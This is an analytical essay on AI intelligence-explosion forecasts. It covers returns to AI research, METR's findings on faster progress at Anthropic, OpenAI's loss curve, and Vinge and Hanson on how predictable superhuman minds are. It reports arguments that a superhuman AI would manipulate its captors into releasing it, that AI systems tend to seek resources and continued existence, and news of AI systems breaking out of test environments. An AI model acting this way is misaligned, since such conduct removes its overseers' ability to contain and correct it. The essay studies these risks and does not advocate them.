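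The table shows how much depends on r. In every row, C starts out growing at a rate of 2.36-fold a year, roughly as fast as leading AI companies have added research staff.

| r | First doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Time to singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 11.8 months | 56 months | no date |
| 1 | 9.7 months | 9.7 months | no date |
| 1.07 | 9.4 months | 7.8 months | 16.6 years |
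| 1.5 | 8.2 months | 2 months | 2.3 years |
| 2.21 | 6.5 months | 7 days | 11.5 months |

The lowest and highest values of r are the ends of Tadepalli's 95% range, calculated from recent AI progress. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a marked slowdown to a singular date less than a year after AI takes over.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of condition in 2025. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research, and estimated the return at between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists other studies, based on computer chess, image recognition and language models, with central estimates between 0.83 and 1.89.

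### Capability and efficiency

People still do part of AI research, so a model that assumes full automation cannot describe the period leading up to it. Such a model also treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, as the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did for the whole economy in 2019.

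In Tadepalli's model, AI technology A improves according to

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, two things improve:

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI research output per unit of computing power = c·A^η

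Tadepalli defines AI's capability as the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency as its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as higher efficiency. The constants μ and η measure how fast capability and efficiency, respectively, improve with A, and c sets the starting level of efficiency.

If efficiency rises but capability does not, the tasks left to people hold everything up. Even with unlimited AI labor on the other tasks, research output cannot exceed

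L·(share only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labor would raise research output about 6-fold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If no task could make up for another, the limits would be only 2-fold and 10-fold. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is why Aghion and colleagues emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

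If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, AI labor is scarce. Chips that run enough AI to do the work of 1,000 people still do the same amount of work when the AI learns new tasks, but spread over more tasks. With a fixed workforce and ideas getting harder to find, progress slows down.

An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

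In the long run, the smaller one replaces r in the table. The same two conditions determine whether A would reach infinity on a finite date, so in this model a software intelligence explosion and a finite-time singularity are the same thing. The human share has to shrink fast enough for this to happen, but full automation is never required.

### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has risen 2.51-fold a year while research staff rose 2.36-fold. The efficiency return is therefore 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

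The efficiency figure pools four estimates that differ widely. One uses the falling price of reaching a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. It shows efficiency growing 3.22-fold a year, which on its own would make the return 1.36. The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains it found appeared only at larger scale, and the rest amounted to about 9% a year, which would make the return about 0.1.

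Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the capability return has to be estimated indirectly. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023, attributing 46% of it to better software and the rest to more computing power, which would no longer grow. Among METR's tasks, long ones are rare enough that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. By these figures, doubling research effort cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit on research output 11-fold.

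That gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. This central estimate is well above 1, but the median across Tadepalli's simulations is only 2.01, because in many of them one task substitutes for another less easily than in the central estimate.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1, as an explosion requires, in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which comes from earlier AI development.

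The simulations are more useful for finding out which measurement matters. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none had an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the growth rate of time horizons, which public debate about AI progress has concentrated on, would remove almost none.

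Some of the model's omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model would count AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, though such AI might transform the whole field. The model also never reaches full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years. Its largest omission could make an explosion less likely. It leaves out experiments, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run AI researchers. Tadepalli also measures staff growth and the price decline over different periods, the first mainly since late 2022 and the second from April 2024 to November 2025.

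### A speed-up at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for the feedback. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result.

The main published measure here is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that a true ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

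With models from all developers included, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can partly examine the estimate of the speed-up, but they have no way to check the 80% attributed to AI.

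For an explosion, the feedback has to keep increasing the pace, and one year of data is too short to show whether it does. If the index instead kept rising at a steady 1.9 times its old rate, that would be a one-off jump of the kind Hanson found in economic history.

### From writing code to faster progress

AI's gains on individual tasks shrink considerably by the time they reach the overall pace of AI research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, that eight times as much code plausibly means individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

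Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much AI has increased research labor. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If AI assistance sped up only the software part, software must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

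The match is interesting but proves little. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the speed-up, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The calculation can also be read as less alarming than Cotra's conclusion that progress could compound extremely rapidly. If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times as much labor, then labor must double more than three times for the pace to double once. The acceleration can continue only if the resulting progress increases AI labor by a similarly large factor again.

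Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this question into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labor, that labor has to increase total research effort even without more chips, and that effort has to produce better AI. Davidson, one of the two researchers who estimated the return in 2025, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about whether more labor is enough without more chips. A doubled pace rules out the strictest bottlenecks, but others could appear later. He therefore sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

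### Could the gains simply have arrived late?

Another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that, around the end of 2024, AI companies began training models to work through problems step by step before answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards those that succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated around that time, though not on every measure. Progress continued in a straight line on a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

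In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the earlier acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until it doubled in late 2025. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to cause OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

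This explanation fits the public index well and would also help explain why the speed-up looks smaller when all developers are included. METR says causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it concluded that AI is now the main cause after seeing internal measurements that nostalgebraist has not seen. Without those measurements, I would put less weight on the 80% than on the acceleration itself.

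A delayed gain would raise the pace of progress once, while feedback from AI would keep raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's line of larger models, and the same pace before and after. That pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast also matches the data quite well. Neither reading requires the pace to still be increasing.

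Davidson also argues that even if nostalgebraist is right and AI did not cause the faster progress, the same research effort must have started to produce more, which also makes an explosion more likely. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a technique like reinforcement learning may be a single large discovery. It raises the return on research only while its gains last, and another may not follow.

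### OpenAI's loss curve

Language models begin their training by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Their pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this measure is key to understanding advances in AI. The post made OpenAI's own figures public.

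According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. It also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

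*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old pace, but would take less than five months at the new one.

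Much of the contrast may come from how slow the earlier period was. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. It also had computing power it had not yet used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw is not certain of this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

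The published values support gw. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss 0.08 below that of GPT-3.5. At 0.022 a year, a fall that large would take more than three and a half years, so loss must have barely improved for much of the time between GPT-4 and early 2026. If the model at 0.76 dates from the middle of 2026, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.045 a year since GPT-4, which is twice the old pace instead of seven times.

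Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Capability therefore accelerated in 2024 even though loss hardly changed.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, as OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the text they produce while working on a problem, and that test scores depend on this ability but loss does not measure it. METR reviewed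 the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The fall alone doesn't show the cause, since larger training runs would lower loss with or without help from AI. Comparing the timing of any breaks would be a better test, because if OpenAI's acceleration came from its own delays, other companies should not have one of the same size at the same time.

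### The case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that physical limits end every trend in hardware. He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess. If intelligence follows the same pattern, self-improvement could continue for a long time without accelerating.

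Computer chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about twenty times over that period while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times, so each doubling of research effort brought almost five doublings of density. If transistors could have done the research themselves, that return would have been far above the threshold for an explosion.

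So diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, and the models of Tadepalli and others already include them. The chess example is also a weak objection, because the condition for an explosion depends on how much research an AI can do, and a steady rise in chess ratings is little evidence of that. Thorstad's argument is stronger when it asks for evidence of accelerating returns before anyone assumes them. The best estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, with a range that extends well below 1, so it does not provide that evidence.

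The need for experiments may be an even greater obstacle. Suppose that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's rough calculation, and that both grew equally fast in the past. Half of the past growth in research effort then came from computing power. In a software explosion, computing power would stop growing, so doubling AI labor would produce only half a doubling of total effort. The efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54, and progress would slow.

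Supporters can reply that AI might choose better experiments and run them at smaller scale. METR also found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

That judgement, which Lorica also reports, covers only a year, and Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks that METR examined. Small experiments also would not help with improvements that work only at large scale. In the study that retrained old designs, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Such improvements accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for a factor of only about 2.6.

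Naam finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. That gap alone does not change the capability return, because the calculation uses the growth rate of time horizons, not their length. But he also claims that the gap is widening, which would lower the return. If time horizons in real research grew at half the rate METR measured, the capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 1.7. It would drop below the threshold of 1 only if they grew less than 30% as fast. Starting from the simulations' median of 2.01, growth at half the measured rate would bring the return to about the threshold.

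A stronger version of the objection concerns the last tasks left to people. Tadepalli assumes that every doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, and bases that fraction on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks whose results are easy to check. If the last tasks require judgement, and AI's judgement improves much more slowly, the human share could stop shrinking and research would run into the limit described above. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this so far. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic also described "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon.

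### Automation in 2027 would not settle it

METR's findings persuaded some forecasters to expect automation much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would choose such an AI working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In February 2026, a simpler model by Kwa, also in METR's *Notes*, had predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

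The group calculates that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which puts events five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of the group published in 2025. This calculation relies on METR's 80%, so the doubts about that figure apply here too. However, METR judges in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, though those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

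Full automation would remove the limit that human researchers impose, but an explosion would still need an efficiency return above 1. With a return of 0.54, progress would slow down after AI took over, unless companies kept adding chips. With a return of 1.07, progress would accelerate gradually, and the first five doublings would take 3.6 years, compared with 4 years under exponential growth. For most of that time, researchers could not distinguish accelerating growth from exponential growth using measurements as uncertain as today's.

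## Does a singularity limit what can be known about the future?

Some writers would say that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman AI arrives, even if researchers could measure the returns to AI research exactly. This limit is the prediction horizon, one of the three senses of "singularity".

### Vinge's argument

The claim comes mainly from Vinge, whose 1993 essay contains an argument in four steps:

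1. People will create minds much more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will then shape most of what happens.
3. People cannot work out what such minds will do.
4. So the models people use to forecast the future will fail once such minds arrive.

Vinge relies mostly on comparisons to support the step about working out what they will do. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows. People can try out actions in their heads, which is thousands of times faster, and machines would be even faster. He concludes that the new era would differ from the human past as much as people differ from lower animals. He adds that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is weak evidence, since a novel needs far more detail about the future than a plan does.

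Faster change alone would shorten how far ahead a planner can forecast. Suppose a planner's models stay useful for three doublings of technology. If each doubling takes ten years, the planner can forecast 30 years ahead. On a hyperbola with k = 1, three doublings take seven-eighths of the time left before the singular date. The planner can then forecast less than nine years ahead when ten years are left, and only 21 months ahead when two years are left. But this range shrinks gradually and at no point disappears.

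Vinge thinks competition would defeat any ban on superhuman machines, but that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make some outcomes likelier than others. That freedom is useful only if someone can tell, at least roughly, how the conditions affect the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in a 1998 comment, which *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted. If nothing at all could be known about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another.

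### A lecture from inside the event horizon

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He published the text as "Inside the Event Horizon" in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). In it, Clark quotes Vinge's remark that our models must be discarded. The event horizon in the title is Kurzweil's metaphor and does not appear in Vinge's essay.

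Clark defines the singularity as AI advancing science and technology so quickly that people find it hard to keep up. He thinks 2026 brought convincing evidence that this has begun, such as AI's work on famous mathematical problems. His claim is milder than Vinge's and still allows advice about what to do. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report, he called for strict international rules and for the tightest human oversight of AI in biology, where it can already create new viruses. He thought governments had only a few years left to build safeguards. He also suggested that more countries could share in the benefits by helping to build data centres.

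People could misuse AI in biology today, and oversight would reduce that danger whatever comes later, so this advice does not depend on guessing the plans of a superhuman mind. The deadline is less certain because it depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

Clark also said that American output could approach $44 trillion in 2030, compared with a little over $30 trillion now, if technical progress continues. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a rather sensational article, sets out the scenarios behind this figure. Without any extra effect from AI, Anthropic's economists expect growth of about 2% a year, of which 1.67 points come from new ideas and 0.33 from a larger workforce. That would bring output to $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. A modest effect from AI raises this to $34.1 trillion, a substantial one to $36.3 trillion and an extreme one to $44.4 trillion.

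The lecture quotes Vinge on discarding models, but its headline figure comes from a fairly ordinary model of growth. Taken literally, the two conflict, but using the model is more defensible because it states what would follow under a particular condition, and others can dispute the condition or the calculation. Many would dispute the condition. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups about the end of 2030, and about 80% of each thought the world would have changed little. The economic effect also depends on more than AI's abilities. An IMF staff note cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) lists other factors, including energy supply, data centres and changes within organisations.

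### Predicting the winner without the moves

The claim that nobody can predict superhuman minds could mean that nobody can predict their exact actions, the outcomes, or anything at all about the world after they arrive. Chess, an example Yudkowsky has often used, shows how different these claims are.

Anyone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play that move and be just as strong, so the details of a stronger player's game are unpredictable almost by definition. Even an observer with a 50% chance of guessing each move would have only about one chance in a trillion of predicting all 40 moves of a typical game.

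The result is much easier to predict. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, gives

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points the expected score is 0.91, and with 800 points it is 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player understands less and less of the stronger one's play, but the result becomes more certain.

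Someone who knew nothing about the players could still make some predictions from the rules of chess. Each bishop will stay on squares of one colour, and the board will never hold more than 32 pieces. So some things can be predicted even in complete ignorance of the minds involved.

Vinge himself predicts outcomes in this way when he argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. For each day the captors experienced, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He does not say what the advice would be, and his argument does not depend on it.

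But in chess everyone knows what both players want. A grandmaster teaching a child may lose on purpose, and the rating difference then predicts the wrong winner. If two players are equally strong, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, so it can't predict which one will win. Outside chess, a more intelligent mind may also find moves that nobody else knew were possible. A planner can therefore forecast that a mind of superior intelligence will probably get what it wants, but the planner also has to know what it wants and whether others of similar ability want something else. Without that information, outcomes are largely unpredictable.

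### Hanson's reply to Vinge

The fullest public test of Vinge's claim took place in 1998, and Hanson describes it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on the claim. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks.

In his own comment, Hanson rejected Vinge's suggestion that people would be as clueless about their successors as goldfish are about people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think in abstractions at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind and language that apply to minds quite unlike their own. Groups also understand things that none of their members understands alone. He expected the view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, with no sharp horizon.

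This is a good argument against an absolute limit on what can be known about the future, but understanding a mind in general terms is much less than being able to predict what it will do. Developers can inspect every number inside a current AI model and still have trouble predicting its behavior.

Hanson also used ordinary economics to argue that if smarter or faster minds make some kinds of production cheaper, output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. A 20% jump in an economy growing by 3% a year equals about six years of growth. Growth would need a further reason to stay faster permanently, such as feedback from AI to AI research. Hanson pointed out that better computers had not helped engineers improve chips any faster, because the design problems had become harder too. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic weakens that example, though the speedup may turn out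 to be a single jump.

Hanson also asked what Vinge meant by "progress". If it means growth in world output, faster processors should already have sped it up, but computers became thousands of times faster between 1970 and 1998 without doing so. Vinge could answer that those computers were not yet doing the thinking that drives progress.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson took the same approach much further. He assumed that people would learn to scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Since copying a worker would be cheap, employers would add copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Wages would therefore fall towards the cost of running the hardware, even as the economy doubled every month or so. This prediction about wages does not depend on knowing what the copies think about.

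The argument requires competition among many employers and an unlimited right to make copies. It would fail if a government restricted copying or one AI controlled the economy, and a singularity might well bring either. The technology has also developed differently so far, since language models became powerful without anybody copying a brain. The economic reasoning applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply, but much of the book's detailed picture depends on the copies having human minds.

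Vinge gave up the strongest version of his claim during the discussion. In a reply that Hanson (1998) forwarded in *Singularity*, he said only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and he welcomed speculation about what would follow. Hanson found this hard to object to and moved on to how soon and how fast the change would come. When Vinge would not defend dates as part of the concept, Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean little more than big changes after superhuman minds arrived.

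Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, kept the word "singularity", arguing that "horizon" would suggest the technological horizons of the past, which flexible human minds had managed to cope with. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. That is possible, but it is a guess about the size of the change and sets no particular limit on what can be known.

### Working forward from the starting conditions

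In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asks which conditions, set in advance, would make a good outcome more likely. He distinguishes internal constraints, on a system's values and abilities, from external constraints, on its contact with the world. Like Vinge, he thinks confinement would fail if a much more intelligent system tried to escape, so a good outcome would depend mostly on the system's values.

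How well a very intelligent machine's initial values predict its later behavior depends on whether reason can rule out some aims. On a view that goes back to David Hume, reason only helps a mind pursue the aims it already has. Such a machine could then have almost any aims and would have no reason to abandon them as it became more capable, so a planner who knew its initial values could predict much of what it would later try to do. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, reason itself rules out some aims. A more intelligent machine might then revise the aims its makers gave it, which would make its initial values a poorer guide.

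Bostrom took the idea further in a 1998 comment. People will create the first superhuman minds, so the creators' values are likely to shape what those minds do. Bostrom suggested that the future might contain a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values that could plausibly prevail, and that the world would stay on whichever track it entered. A forecaster could list the tracks without knowing which one the world would take.

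The argument depends on developers being able to give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, and there is some reason to worry about that. 财联社 mentions that AI systems had broken out of test environments and into outside websites and databases before Clark's lecture. If several powerful systems with different values compete, the result may also be one that none of their developers intended. In such cases the starting conditions still affect the outcome, but perhaps nobody can say how.

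### Physical limits and shared aims

Some forecasts hold regardless of what superhuman minds want. No signal travels faster than light, so nothing built on Earth can affect the nearest star, about four light years away, in less than four years. Energy sets a closer limit. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as people use, so energy use would match it after about 13 doublings. That would take about 400 years at 2.3% growth a year, but 13 years if energy use doubled every year.

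Limits like these are reliable because they rest on well-tested physics, but they are too loose for most decisions because they allow the world to change almost beyond recognition. Max More, another contributor in 1998, proposed tighter limits. He argued that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experimental results and would need slower people to cooperate. But a cleverer mind might learn the same things from fewer experiments, or replace people with robots, so the transition itself could loosen these limits.

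A different kind of forecast starts from aims that most agents would share. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek energy, materials and continued existence unless their designers prevented it, because these help with nearly any long-term goal. In his comment, Bostrom makes a bolder prediction of this kind, that a superhuman civilisation would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

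These predictions assume that the systems have lasting goals and few constraints on how they pursue them. A system trained to finish a limited task and then stop might not seek extra resources at all. Planners can therefore use shared aims to identify what to guard against in some kinds of AI, but not to establish that people will build those kinds.

### Which planning inputs survive

Most plans combine several kinds of information about the future, and a transition to superhuman AI would not damage them equally.

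| Input | Example | Use after the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Nothing travels faster than light | Reliable, but seldom decisive |
| Conditional forecasts | If workers can be copied cheaply and employers compete, wages fall | As good as the weakest assumption |
| State of the world on entry | Who controls the most capable AI | Knowable in advance, though its effects may fade |
| Trend extrapolation | Output keeps growing by 2% a year | Fails |
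| Base rates from calmer periods | A major new technology appears once in a generation | Fails if counted per year |
| Usual costs and lead times | A new drug takes ten years | Fails for anything AI can speed up |
| Unchanged institutions | Income tax still pays for pensions | Cannot be taken for granted |

Trend extrapolation fails because it assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. The choice of trend can mislead as well. Alexander Chislenko, also commenting in 1998, observed that forecasters had focused first on population and then on energy use, and that growth in both had slowed. They had then turned to expansion into space, and dropped that for computing power before it could slow too. He suspected that people pay most attention to a quantity when it is about to peak.

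Base rates need a different correction. Clark suggests that AI could change how often people invent technologies as general as the internet. If such inventions arrived once every 25 years when only people did research, and research became five times as productive, a planner should expect one about every five years. The old yearly rate would then be wrong, even if it came from centuries of good data. Counting inventions per unit of research would correct for this, although the time between inventions would lengthen again if ideas kept getting harder to find.

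Conditional forecasts hold up better because they state what they depend on, so a planner can drop a forecast as soon as an assumption fails. But each added assumption makes it less likely that all of them will hold. If a forecast needs four independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of holding, all four will hold only 41% of the time. Short chains of reasoning are therefore more useful after a transition than detailed scenarios. When nobody can give such probabilities, planners need methods for choosing among actions under deep uncertainty.

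People can do more about the state of the world at the start of the transition than about any other input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this starting point matters for more than whether humanity aligns AI with its aims. AI that replaced human researchers could compress decades of technical change into years or months, and people would have to deal with much of it using the laws and institutions they already had. The paper therefore argues against an "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and loses control for good, or succeeds and lets AI solve every other problem.

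Some starting conditions may have no lasting effect, because later minds could undo them. A planner can partly allow for this by asking whether a condition would help under very different forecasts. Preventing more people from getting the means to make dangerous viruses would protect people whether AI progress exploded or soon stalled, whereas training a million more programmers would be useful only if AI stopped improving.

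## How does a possible break change the assessment of long-term risk?

Before deciding how much to spend on protecting people through a period of rapid change, a planner needs an estimate of how dangerous that period would be. Such estimates usually start from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h is the hazard rate at each moment, then

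cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. A constant rate of 0.1% a year gives a total hazard of 0.1 over a century, which is a cumulative risk of 9.5%. Over 10,000 years the total is 10, and a catastrophe is almost certain. Humanity can therefore survive in the very long run only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite.

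### Does danger come with years or with inventions?

Nuclear weapons are a danger in every year that countries keep them ready to fire. Training an AI system more capable than any before it is dangerous because nobody knows how it will behave until it exists. Following Nick Bostrom, Gan (2026) calls the first kind of danger state hazard and the second step hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Slower progress means more years of state hazard, but the total step hazard from developing the same systems stays the same.

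If all danger were state hazard, faster progress would be safer. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show this by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

total hazard = ∫ h(A)/(dA/dt) dA

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative hazard at that level. If progress stops at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

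In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft by Aschenbrenner objected that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard would surely drop to almost nothing because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That is true of step hazard, but existing dangers such as nuclear weapons would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now cover both kinds of hazard by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 10^ζ, but the same amount of progress takes a tenth of the time, so the total hazard is multiplied by 10^(ζ−1).

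The table applies this to a hypothetical century of inventions. At the usual pace, their total hazard is 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 39%. The table shows the risk if the same inventions arrive in ten years.

| ζ | Yearly hazard multiplied by | Total hazard | Risk over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state hazard) | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1 (pure step hazard) | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
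| 1.5 | 32 | 1.6 | 79% |

Nobody has measured ζ for any real technology. A value above 1 means inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together, for example because people have less time to learn from one before the next appears.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a tenfold acceleration is likely once AI can match human researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued.

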